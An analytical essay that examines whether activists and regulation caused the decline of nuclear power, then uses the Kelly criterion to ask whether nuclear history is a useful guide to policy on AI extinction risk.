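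Cohen concludes that the regulatory ratchet quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation. He gets this by multiplying two doublings, one from longer construction times and one from more expensive labour and materials. His own numbers don't quite support either doubling. Inflation and interest multiplied costs by 1.45 for a plant started in 1973 and by 3.2 for one started in 1980. But the inflation rate in these estimates also rose, from 4 percent to 12 percent, so longer construction explains only part of the difference.

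The other doubling applies to a typical plant. Between 1976 and 1988, the cost of labour and materials rose by 13.6 percent a year at the median nuclear plant and by 8.4 percent at the cheapest ones, while inflation averaged 5.7 percent. After inflation, costs therefore rose by a factor of about 2.4 at the median plant but only by about 35 percent at the cheapest. The cost of a coal plant, which the NRC did not regulate, rose by about 25 percent. Cohen says typical plants suffered more from changes during construction. He may be right, but the same agency regulated all the nuclear plants, and he doesn't show that the cheapest ones escaped its changes. The Breakthrough Institute gives the example of St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took just six years to build and cost about $3,100 a kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

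### What opponents achieved in licensing hearings

None of these studies measures what activists did. Linda Cohen's *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979) comes closest. She examined the files on 116 reactors that utilities applied for between 1966 and 1974. Members of the public could raise objections at a hearing by becoming "intervenors" in a licensing case. Serious participation required lawyers and expert witnesses, and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

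The intervenors almost never changed a plant. Even the well-funded groups won a major concession on only 4 percent of the issues they raised. Of those four cases, two were about procedure, and in the other two opponents forced the utilities to install cooling towers. But when intervenors challenged the rules on emergencies, such as the assumptions about very unlikely accidents, the wait for a construction permit grew by about 18 months. The licensing boards consistently ruled that they had no power to decide such questions. Procedural manoeuvres by themselves made no measurable difference.

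Linda Cohen estimated that delays of this kind raised the cost of a plant by up to 10 percent. Applications that nobody contested were also taking longer. One made in 1966 took about 18 months, while one made in 1973 took about 45 months, because the agency had more cases and a more complicated review. Activists were partly responsible for that too, since the Calvert Cliffs lawsuit had forced the agency to carry out fuller environmental reviews.

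An extra 10 percent is a real cost, but it can't explain why plants cost three times their estimates. If activists caused most of the overruns, they must have done it indirectly, by frightening the public, which pressed regulators to tighten the rules for every plant. Bernard Cohen argues that they did. *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It* (Penney 2022) reports that by 1978, a year before Three Mile Island, the NRC was adding about 1.3 new requirements per working day. The NRC added some of them in response to public alarm and others in response to real engineering problems, and nobody has sorted them into the two groups.

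### Demand, mistakes and gas

Penney is unsympathetic to the environmental movement, but he places much of the blame on the industry. For decades, manufacturers had tested each new generating unit in the field before producing it in quantity. In the 1960s they began selling much larger units without a prototype. Quality suffered, and utilities had to pay for redesigns. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission limited the size of new reactors so that companies could catch up. The limit was a stricter rule from a safety agency, but activists had little to do with it.

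Demand for electricity then grew more slowly than expected. Between 1960 and 1973 it had grown by 7.3 percent a year, a rate that doubles demand in about ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by 2.2 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes about 32 years. Utilities that had ordered reactors to meet the faster growth no longer needed many of them. Oil had become expensive, but so had borrowing, and building a reactor requires a lot of borrowing.

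Utilities had given up on dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, though two estimates of the number don't fit together well. Penney counts 80 nuclear plants cancelled between 1974 and 1978. Koomey and colleagues say that 40 percent of all American cancellations came before the accident, which would be fewer than 50 if utilities abandoned a little over 100 reactors in all. One group in Washington State kept building and eventually defaulted on $2.5 billion of bonds.

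In the mid-1980s the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, listed reasons why utilities considered reactors too risky. The list, quoted in the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), starts with uncertain demand, followed by high capital costs, operating problems, increasing regulation and growing public opposition. Several of these made the others worse. For example, a utility with no urgent need for power had less reason to build quickly, and slower construction meant more interest to pay and more time for the rules to change.

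Natural gas was a cheaper alternative, at least in later years, and gas turbines cost little to build. In 1970 a nuclear executive warned that gas would become "absolutely unavailable in the long term", according to *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a website where people discuss AI risk. The shortage never came, and fracking later made gas abundant in the United States. Davis wrote in 2011 that high construction costs already made reactors hard to justify economically, even before counting accident risk or waste.

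The attempted revival of the 2000s is the strongest evidence that a licence was not enough to get a reactor built. The government simplified licensing, and a 2005 act added financial incentives. By early 2009 companies had applied to build 26 new plants, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. The NRC eventually licensed 14 reactors, but companies completed only two, both at Vogtle in Georgia and with large government loans. The owners of two others, at the VC Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

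transhumanist_atom_understander thinks the financial crisis of 2008 did more harm to this revival than cheap gas, because electricity demand stopped growing afterwards. A commenter answered with a study estimating that fracking cut gas prices by more than 45 percent. Either way, the NRC had given permission for twelve reactors that nobody finished. A critic can still argue that its rules had made the designs too expensive before anyone applied, but he can't say that it refused to let companies build.

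### Shoreham

Local opponents stopped at least one finished plant, the Shoreham reactor, which the Long Island Lighting Company built in Suffolk County, New York. Bernard Cohen, who tells the story from the industry's side, says that opponents stretched the construction permit hearings by three years, partly by reading newspaper articles aloud for days. One of their experts, who claimed to hold two doctorates, was an impostor.

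By early 1984 the plant was nearly complete and already a financial disaster. It had cost $5,192 a kilowatt, more than five times as much as McGuire 2, which Duke Power had built in North Carolina under the same federal regulator.

The NRC required practice evacuations of the surrounding area, and these needed help from the local police. Suffolk County refused to take part, which kept the finished plant closed for years. The NRC eventually ruled that the police would help in a real accident and issued the licence. The governor of New York then arranged for the state to buy the plant for $1 and dismantle it. The utility recovered much of its money through tax savings, so taxpayers across the country helped pay for a plant that never operated commercially.

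High construction costs can't explain Shoreham's closure, because the utility had already spent the money and a finished reactor is cheap to run. Opposition stopped the plant, at the point when closing it wasted the most money. But regulation, in the sense critics usually mean, was only part of the cause. The NRC's evacuation rule gave the county a way to fight the plant, but the agency ended up supporting the plant, and elected politicians closed it. Shoreham also doesn't explain why utilities never completed about a hundred other reactors, most of which faced no such fight at the end.

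### France, the United States, Germany and Italy

All four countries had large anti-nuclear movements, but some had much more opportunity to affect policy than others. The French movement had almost none. A small group of state engineers ran the ministry, the utility and the research agency, and Grubler found no case between 1970 and 1999 in which the safety regulators acted independently of this group. Protest grew between 1975 and 1977, then faded after some demonstrations turned violent and people saw that nothing would change the policy. In 1981 François Mitterrand won the presidency after promising to halt new orders until the country had held a debate and a referendum. Parliament debated the question for two days, and the programme went on much as before.

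France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity, but it ended with rising costs and very few new orders, even though the opposition had almost no influence there. In 1973, planners expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. By 1988 the reactors were running at 61 percent of capacity, according to transhumanist_atom_understander. EDF exported electricity and encouraged people to heat their homes with it, but still had too many plants.

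Italian opponents had the most direct opportunity to stop reactors, because Italy puts some laws to a popular vote. In a 1987 referendum, between 70 and 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three technical questions. A later government called the resulting plant closures a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and planned new reactors. In 2011, just after Fukushima, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan. AI Impacts sees Italy as a country that has refused nuclear power for decades, and public opposition was almost certainly the cause.

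In Germany, the Greens helped decide the first nuclear phase-out after they entered the national government in 1998, but no company had started building a new reactor there since 1982. AI Impacts attributes that halt to rising regulatory costs. German opponents of nuclear power therefore clearly influenced the political decision to close existing plants, but their effect on new construction is harder to separate from that of rising costs, which France also experienced.

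American opponents had few ways to end the nuclear programme, and they never won a national vote or a ban. But they could delay individual plants through hearings, courts, and state and county governments. Delay mattered more in the United States than it would have in France, because a private utility had to pay interest on each stalled plant and persuade state officials to let it pass the cost on to customers.

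The comparison supports the critics' claim that opponents of nuclear power deprived their countries of reactors in Italy and later in Germany. It gives less support to the claim that regulation made an otherwise cheap technology unaffordable in the United States. Costs also rose in France without effective opposition, and American utilities cancelled dozens of orders when demand slowed. Activists and the rules they encouraged were probably a substantial cause of the American halt, but it is hard to see how they could have been the only one.

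### "Regulation killed nuclear"

People who worry about AI disagree about whether this phrase is a fair summary. They include effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often work on AI risk. One of them objected in an online discussion that people use nuclear power as a quick warning against regulating AI, without arguing the case. For AI to repeat that history, he said, constantly changing rules would have to interrupt large training runs halfway through, until AI became too expensive to compete with human workers. Repealing the rules would then fail to revive the industry, because its engineers would have left and nobody would remember how to build the models cheaply.

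He found this hard to take literally, and thought rules on vaccine trials were a better example of regulation holding back progress. Another participant replied that over-regulation had played a huge part in making nuclear power uncompetitive, even if the short version skips over other causes. They were partly addressing different questions, since the reply is about what happened to reactors and the objection is mainly about whether it could happen to AI in the same way. A training run takes months, while a reactor took a decade, so there is much less time for the rules to change during one.

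transhumanist_atom_understander accepts that over-regulation was one of nuclear power's three main problems, along with competition from gas and stagnant demand. The post says they are "easy to list, hard to rank". It complains that technology enthusiasts usually mention only the first. But it doesn't try to estimate how large each was, so it can't show that regulation mattered less than the other two.

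In his reply to Andreessen's manifesto, the economist John Quiggin calls nuclear power "a dead duck" and says that a techno-optimist should celebrate solar power instead. In 2023 the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the capacity of all its reactors. This comparison overstates solar's output, because panels produce nothing at night and a gigawatt of panels yields far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors. Still, solar prices fell rapidly while reactor prices rose. Koomey and colleagues attribute the difference to where the work is done, since factories mass-produce solar panels while crews build most of a reactor on site.

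Quiggin's argument is about what to build now. He concedes that solar and wind were prohibitively expensive in the late 1990s, and that supporting nuclear power made sense then. So cheap solar power doesn't excuse anyone who helped to stop reactors in the 1970s, when the likely alternative was coal. (Quiggin would also like to slow down AI, so he rejects both halves of Andreessen's comparison.)

### The NRC since 2025

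Recent American policy tests whether nuclear regulation can be loosened after decades of tightening. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, less than half the time it had been taking. In July 2026, the agency proposed dropping ALARA.

Regulators can therefore loosen a rule that has stood for half a century, though the NRC had shown little wish to do so on its own. A supporter of AI regulation could take some comfort from the reversal, but a critic could reply that fifty years is a long time to wait for a correction. The new rule is also not yet final, and opponents may challenge it.

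It will take longer to learn whether looser rules make reactors cheaper. Some of the costs that built up under the old rules may remain after those rules are loosened. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and VC Summer placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. Faster licensing reduces interest costs, and fewer inspections might save some labour, but the United States has built so few reactors since the 1980s that it also has to train people to build them again.

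## Natural experiments and models: deaths and emissions from lost nuclear power

The second step of the critics' argument is that fossil fuels replaced the missing nuclear power, and that the resulting pollution killed people and warmed the climate. Researchers can't identify the individual victims, because air pollution kills through heart and lung diseases that have many other causes. They have to rely on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if reactors had kept running or utilities had built more of them.

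A sudden reactor shutdown gives researchers a natural experiment, an event outside their control that lets them compare affected places with unaffected ones. Such studies have found harms on the scale of hundreds of deaths a year, or perhaps a thousand. Estimates of millions of deaths come from models of a world with many more reactors, and they depend far more on the modeller's assumptions.

### When working reactors stopped

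In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility in the American South, shut down all five of its nuclear reactors, three at Browns Ferry in March and two at Sequoyah in August. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini 2014; later version in *Nature Energy*, 2017) compared the eighteen months before the shutdown with the eighteen months after. The study used monthly output figures for the TVA's large power stations, daily readings of airborne particles, and the records of almost 56,000 births.

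Coal plants made up for the lost electricity roughly one for one. The Paradise plant in Kentucky took on about a quarter of it and nearly doubled its output, while output at several others barely changed. Severnini could therefore compare births near plants that were burning more coal with births near plants that weren't. Near Paradise, average birth weight fell by 134 grams, from a normal weight of about 3,270 grams, and babies were born about four days earlier. He calls the drop "really, really surprising" in Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*.

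Severnini's estimate of the effect on birth weight is surprising enough to raise some doubt. It comes from a single county and, for the same added pollution, is at least twice what other researchers have found. The Cumberland plant raised particle levels around it about as much as Paradise did, yet birth weights there did not clearly fall. Severnini's explanation is that particles do harm only above about 50 micrograms per cubic metre, a level exceeded near Paradise but not near Cumberland. But something else may have lowered birth weights near Paradise. A drought that year also cut the TVA's hydroelectric output by about 5 terawatt-hours, roughly a quarter of the reactors' previous annual output, so the coal plants would have burned more coal even if the reactors had kept running. Severnini does adjust for rainfall and temperature. His evidence that coal replaced nuclear power is much stronger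 than his evidence on how badly this affected babies.

The German closures were larger, and Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the resulting deaths in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They collected hourly data from 2010 to 2017, when Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each power station's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and other factors, then ran it with and without the closed reactors.

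According to the model, the closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10 and gas 8, with brown coal supplying most of the rest. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36 million tonnes a year, or 13 percent, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

That death toll depends heavily on the method. Jarvis and colleagues got it by multiplying each power station's extra emissions by published estimates of the harm those emissions do. When they instead used pollution monitors near the power stations and counted only people living within 20 kilometres, the estimated cost of the deaths halved, which implies about 540 deaths a year. They prefer the higher figure because its method covers more pollutants and better accounts for how far pollution travels.

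The 2020 draft estimated the total cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year, or about €11 billion. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the published article, which has the same title.

The phase-out helped the climate only if it made Germany build more renewable power than it otherwise would have. Wind and solar power grew fast enough to replace most of the lost electricity by volume, as defenders of the phase-out can point out, but Germany could have built the wind farms and solar panels anyway and closed coal plants instead of reactors. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that, without the phase-out, Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity in 2017. Under that assumption, the estimated annual cost of the phase-out fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Deschenes (2022) reports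 in *Out of phase* that coal and imports still replaced most of the nuclear power when the researchers extended the data to 2019.

The carbon figure may overstate the net increase in emissions. German power stations must buy emission permits from a limited European supply, so some of the extra carbon dioxide in Germany may have forced cuts elsewhere. The death toll doesn't have this problem, because soot from a coal plant harms the people who live downwind even if emissions fall elsewhere.

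Closing a reactor also removes the risk that it will melt down. Jarvis and colleagues value this benefit, together with the savings on nuclear waste, at only $0.2 billion a year. As a check, they calculated how high the risk of an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimates of the Fukushima accident's cost are about $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even only if it removed a one-in-three chance of an accident that costly over the same period.

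The researchers cite an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50 percent chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of those reactors, so its chance of such an accident over 21 years was at most about 1 percent. Even at the lowest published cost of €3 billion a year, the phase-out would break even only if that chance were a little under 10 percent.

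In Japan the harm came partly from the price of electricity. After Fukushima the country stopped all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which was expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared regions, because prices rose most in those that had relied most on nuclear power. They found that as prices rose, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that held 28 percent of the population.

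Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) count 1,232 deaths from the accident's evacuation and a projected 130 from its radiation. They conclude that stopping the reactors killed more people than the accident did. This is true only if the rest of Japan responded to high prices much as those cities did, since the deaths in the cities alone don't exceed the accident's total. The 2021 journal version dropped the comparison from its abstract and the precautionary principle from its title. On the other hand, the estimate of deaths from stopping the reactors leaves out those caused by smoke from the extra fossil fuel.

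Coal does not always replace a closed reactor. Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman found that when California lost the San Onofre plant in 2012, gas plants in the state filled the gap. By the death rates that AI Impacts cites, gas kills about an eighth as many people as coal for the same amount of electricity. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality* simulates a year without nuclear power across the whole American grid, in which a mixture of coal, gas and oil replaces the lost electricity.

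### Reactors that nobody built

The anti-nuclear movement is blamed mostly for reactors that were never built, and the effects of closing reactors are a poor guide to the effects of not building them. When a working reactor closes, existing coal and gas plants have to generate more electricity almost immediately. A utility that decides against a new reactor has years to choose an alternative and can spend the money in other ways. If growth in demand has slowed, as it did in the United States after 1973, the utility may not need a replacement.

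Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to estimate what the world lost when reactor building slowed. Their preliminary paper covers 34 countries that have had nuclear power. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, each country's fleet grew by about 0.3 fewer reactors a year on average. Over 38 years, this comes to 0.301 × 34 × 38, or about 389 missing reactors, compared with about 440 in operation worldwide.

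The researchers then used satellite images from 2001 to 2020 to measure how much haze cleared over the nearest city when a nuclear plant opened. They estimated that the cleaner air saved about 816,000 years of life per plant. Multiplying by 389 gives 318 million years of life lost since Chernobyl. They warn against taking this number literally, because they don't know whether a reactor in the 1980s would have displaced as much fossil fuel as one does now.

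A more basic problem is that the researchers attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl, even though reactors stopped opening in the United States largely because of decisions made eight or more years before the accident. Reactors take many years to build, and American orders had ended in 1978. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) also treats the accident as just one factor in the industry's decline.

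The figure of 318 million years of life is also hard to reconcile with other estimates of coal's harm. A large reactor generates about 7 terawatt-hours a year. If the 389 reactors had opened at a steady pace over the 38 years, they would have generated about 50,000 terawatt-hours. At AI Impacts' rate of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, coal plants producing the same electricity would have killed about 1.3 million people. Those people would have had to lose an average of almost 250 years of life each to reach the 318 million total.

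Part of the explanation may be that the satellite estimate is for whole nuclear plants, many with several reactors, while the 389 are single reactors. The paper's evidence that reactor building slowed and that the air gets cleaner when a nuclear plant opens is stronger than its evidence for how many people died.

### How the models work

Modellers estimate deaths from lost nuclear power by calculating how much electricity was lost, deciding which fuels replaced it, and multiplying the amount from each fuel by that fuel's death rate. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, applies this method to Germany. The researchers subtract each later year's nuclear output from the 132.9 terawatt-hours produced in 2010 and add up the differences, which gives 1,086 terawatt-hours lost by March 2026. They assume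 that coal replaced 98 percent of this and gas 2 percent.

The table repeats the calculation with AI Impacts' death rates of 25 per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The last two columns use the fuel mix that Jarvis and colleagues found for 2011 to 2017.

| | Electricity if coal replaced 98% (TWh) | Deaths | Electricity with the mixture Jarvis and colleagues found (TWh) | Deaths |
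|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1,064 | 26,600 | 708 | 17,700 |
| Gas | 22 | 65 | 169 | 510 |
| Imports | 0 | 0 | 208 | not counted |
| Nuclear power lost | −1,086 | −33 | −1,086 | −33 |
| Total | | 26,600 | | 18,200 |

Núñez-Mujica and colleagues' own total is 24,500 deaths because they use slightly lower death rates. The choice of fuels changes the result by almost a third, while deaths from nuclear power hardly affect it. The second calculation leaves out imported electricity, which matters because some of it came from foreign coal plants.

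Estimates for the same country can differ by much more than this. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of avoidable emissions. An earlier edition of WePlanet's campaign report, *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated 19,200 deaths and 730 million tonnes, and the 2026 edition estimates 950 million tonnes. The same two researchers worked on the lowest and the highest of these estimates. The lowest relies on hourly records that begin only in 2015, so it may cover fewer years. Even so, a reader who sees only one of these estimates can't tell how uncertain it is.

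Núñez-Mujica and colleagues also say, wrongly, that the death toll they estimate is about six times the most pessimistic estimate for Chernobyl. Their comparison implies about 4,000 Chernobyl deaths, which is what a United Nations forum projected for the most heavily exposed people. Other estimates, which include small doses across Europe, reach tens of thousands.

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, applied the same kind of multiplication to the whole world. They estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of emissions between 1971 and 2009, assuming that coal would have supplied nearly all of the electricity. The death estimate can't be used directly as the number of deaths that the anti-nuclear movement caused, because it covers only deaths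 prevented by reactors that the movement failed to stop.

Benjamin Sovacool and other critics replied that nuclear power should be compared with renewable power and energy efficiency. That objection is reasonable for Kharecha and Hansen's projections for the coming decades, but much weaker for the 1970s and 1980s, before wind and solar power were affordable.

Peter Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, estimated what would have happened if the cost of reactors had kept falling and construction had kept speeding up, as they did in the early years of nuclear power. By his estimate, reactors would cost about a tenth of what they do, and nuclear power would have replaced between 69,000 and 186,000 terawatt-hours of coal and gas power by 2015. He concluded that this would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

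Lang's upper estimate of 9.5 million deaths works out at about 51 deaths per terawatt-hour, twice AI Impacts' rate for coal. The estimate depends even more on the assumption that the early trends could have lasted. Lang used the same cost records as Lovering and colleagues, in which many of the cheap early reactors were small demonstration plants, and costs rose even in France. If the early trends would have ended anyway, opposition to nuclear power did not cause most of the deaths Lang counted.

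Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate what would have happened in the United States without the Three Mile Island accident. They compare American reactor building with a weighted average of other countries and conclude that the country would have about 200 more reactors. They also argue, based on the value of patents, that the accident discouraged research, and that without it the reactors would be about three times as powerful. By their estimate, nuclear power would supply 94 percent of American electricity, coal would have disappeared by 2002, and 2.3 million people would not have died early.

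The claim about reactor power is hard to believe. The accident didn't stop France, South Korea or China from building reactors, and nobody has built one three times as powerful as a typical American reactor. The death toll also looks too high. It averages 56,000 a year from 1979 to 2020, which is more than all American coal plants would have caused in a peak year. Those plants generated about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year at their peak, which would mean 50,000 deaths at AI Impacts' rate.

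The weakest part of these models is their estimate of how many reactors were never built because of opposition. The death rates are uncertain by perhaps a factor of two or three, but the number of missing reactors can be almost anything, depending on whether the modeller thinks costs and demand would have allowed them. Even if opposition prevented only ten large reactors from running for thirty years, coal plants running in their place would have generated about 2,100 terawatt-hours and killed around 50,000 people.

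### Did regulation produce the safety record?

All of these calculations take nuclear power's low death rate as given. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, two safety engineers, argue that this low rate partly results from the strict regulation that critics blame for the industry's decline. If they are right, we can't assume that lightly regulated reactors would have been both as cheap as critics hope and as safe as existing ones.

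There is good evidence that precautions matter. Chernobyl lacked the kind of containment building that held at Three Mile Island. Two Japanese plants, Onagawa and Fukushima, are an even closer comparison. Onagawa was nearer to the 2011 earthquake and faced waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre sea wall. It shut down safely, and people took refuge there. Fukushima's sea wall was 5.7 metres high, and its unsealed backup generators were in the basement. Poberejsky and Gex quote the chairman of the official inquiry, who called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster".

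Reactors would have to become much more dangerous before coal was safer. The world's reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, and generating that much power from coal would kill about 67,000 people a year. If an accident like Chernobyl eventually kills 4,000 people, it would take about seventeen of them every year to kill as many people as coal. Even at 60,000 deaths per accident, near the high end of the estimates, it would take more than one a year. Looser rules would surely have caused more accidents, but it is very hard to believe they would have caused that many.

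The comparison with gas is closer. If gas plants replaced the world's reactors, they would kill about 8,000 people a year. At 60,000 deaths per accident, nuclear power would be just as deadly if an accident like Chernobyl happened every seven or eight years.

Accidents also cause harm besides deaths. Fukushima may cost Japan between $330 billion and $750 billion, and it led governments to close reactors thousands of miles away that had nothing wrong with them. A rule that prevents one meltdown may therefore keep other reactors open. Safety advocates could reasonably argue that a nuclear industry can't survive without strict regulation.

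However, Guerra and Khlaaf's argument is about regulation as a whole, while critics like Bernard Cohen mostly object to requirements that regulators added later. The containment building at Three Mile Island, for example, was built before the rules that followed the accident. Quite possibly, the early rules prevented most of the deaths and many later ones only added cost, but no study has separated their effects.

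Rules that stop new reactors can make nuclear power more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to those in other countries. Utilities kept old reactors running because they weren't building new ones. Older reactors and older designs have had more accidents, so the researchers estimate that the average risk rose.

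### Accidents, governments and activists

Even if these death tolls were all right, activists would not be to blame for all of them. They had little direct part in the Tennessee shutdown. NRC inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and the TVA itself shut down the reactors there after instrument problems. At Sequoyah, a contractor the TVA had hired found that the reactors could not be shut down safely in an accident.

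Severnini attributes the NRC's new strictness to the public backlash after Three Mile Island. Activists contributed to that backlash. Two months before the accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists had asked the government to close the plant and fifteen other reactors. But the inspectors were finding real faults. A critic who blames activists for the smaller babies near Paradise would have to say that the TVA should have kept running reactors it couldn't safely shut down.

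In Japan, the earthquake and the plant's poor defences caused the accident. Officials then had to decide whether to evacuate before anyone knew how much radiation would escape, and far more people died in the evacuation they ordered than radiation is likely to kill. The deaths from high electricity prices came from a later decision to keep undamaged reactors closed across the country. The government had years to reconsider that decision and could have restarted the safest reactors sooner.

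Activists bear much more responsibility in Germany, where their party helped to write the first phase-out and an estimated 250,000 people protested after Fukushima. But neither the movement nor the accident alone can explain the German decision. Other countries with reactors kept theirs open after Fukushima, and a few months before it, the movement had failed to stop Merkel's government from extending the lives of Germany's reactors.

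German politicians also chose to close reactors before coal plants. In 2014 Sigmar Gabriel, the minister in charge of energy and leader of the Social Democrats, wrote that the country could not give up nuclear power and coal at the same time. His party had longstanding ties to coal miners. A government that wanted to please the anti-nuclear movement could still have saved many lives by closing the dirtiest coal plants first and the reactors later.

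Companies and unions that depended on fossil fuels had their own reasons to oppose reactors. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40 percent relative to other companies in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident. Members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, but only after the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began giving about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, while the average member gave one every four years. They did not start speaking more about health in general, which suggests that they were defending coal.

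These findings show that the opposition included companies as well as activists. They don't prove that the companies' money changed many votes, since companies may give to politicians who are already coming to agree with them. The two groups also overlapped. In 1970 the head of Atlantic Richfield, an oil company, gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against nuclear power.

According to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), several leading environmental thinkers and organisations in the 1970s and 1980s recommended coal over nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel" until something better came along. They bear more responsibility for the pollution than campaigners who opposed both. The same study finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. It describes this as suggestive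 evidence that local opposition raised the cost of reactors. Nobody has used this finding to estimate how many reactors opponents prevented, and without such an estimate no one can say how many of the deaths they caused.

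## Decision theory: whether nuclear power is a guide to an extinction risk

Even if the critics are right about nuclear power, and the campaigners caused every death in the highest estimates, the critics still need an argument connecting nuclear power to AI. They make it in steps 3 and 5 of the charge, where they claim that AI safety advocates warn of the same kind of danger and that the benefits lost will exceed the harm avoided. Neither claim can be tested against death rates from coal, because nobody has observed the harm that the advocates fear. Both claims depend on how people should choose when they are unsure what will happen, which is the subject of decision theory.

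### Alexander's reply to Aaronson

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about reasoning and AI, answered Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* in March 2023. He accepts what Aaronson says about the campaigners and adds a similar example. He writes that cities made builders go through repeated reviews to prevent harm and ended up with unaffordable rents. He agrees that technology in general is "a great bet".

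He objects to the size of the stake. A society that invents gasoline, refrigerants and medicines will sometimes hurt people, but it survives and can correct its mistakes. If advanced AI could kill everyone, building it means betting all of civilisation on one outcome, which a sensible gambler wouldn't do even with good odds. So a person can regret the campaign against reactors and still want to stop AI.

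One reader objected that Alexander assumes other technologies fail in limited and predictable ways, but carbon dioxide once seemed harmless, and the damage from burning coal turned out to be global. Another suspected that opponents of nuclear power had thought a catastrophe about as likely as Alexander thinks an AI catastrophe is. If so, they could have used his argument themselves.

### The Kelly criterion

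Alexander takes his rule from gambling. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of their money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that they can make again and again. Suppose the bet pays even money and the gambler wins with probability p. Staking a fraction f of their money multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Kelly's rule is to choose the f that makes the expected logarithm of the result as large as possible:

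p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is largest when f = 2p − 1. With a 75 percent chance of winning, the gambler should stake half. The table shows what happens to $100 over five such bets.

| | Stake half each time | Stake everything each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $305 | $759 |
| Median result | $253 | $0 |
| Chance of losing everything | 0% | 76% |

A gambler who stakes everything on each of five bets must win them all to have any money left, so the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent. The average payoff is high only because the other 24 percent of gamblers finish with $3,200.

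Alexander applies this to a society that develops ten technologies, each as likely to destroy the world as to improve it enormously. The chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. Almost all such societies are destroyed, even though the average outcome may still look wonderful if the few that survive are rich enough.

The example depends on even odds of disaster. If each technology had a 2 percent chance of ending the world, the highest risk Aaronson said he might accept, a society would have an 82 percent chance of surviving all ten. At 10 percent each, its chance would be 35 percent. Those are still bad odds, but the example gives no reason to think that ten such technologies are coming, or that AI is one of them.

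How much to stake also depends on how much the gambler values winning. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) describes Kelly's rule as right for someone with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of their money equally. Someone who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything each time. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, defended something close to this in an interview quoted in *Fermi Paradox and the St Petersburg Paradox*. The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether repeated double-or-nothing bets on the world would leave nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that they might instead lead to an "enormously valuable existence".

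*Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* defends the rule on other grounds. No rival strategy will finish ahead of Kelly's more than half the time, whatever the gambler values. That is a good reason to use the rule in a casino, but humanity isn't competing with anyone who faces the same bets.

Taken literally, logarithmic utility is too strict to guide decisions about AI. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no benefit could justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. Refusing AI might also leave people exposed to extinction from some other cause, so logarithmic utility could forbid refusal too. One of Alexander's readers noted that Kelly's rule lets a gambler make many small bets and raise them as winnings grow, which is roughly how companies have released successive models. That approach is safe only if the first serious loss is small.

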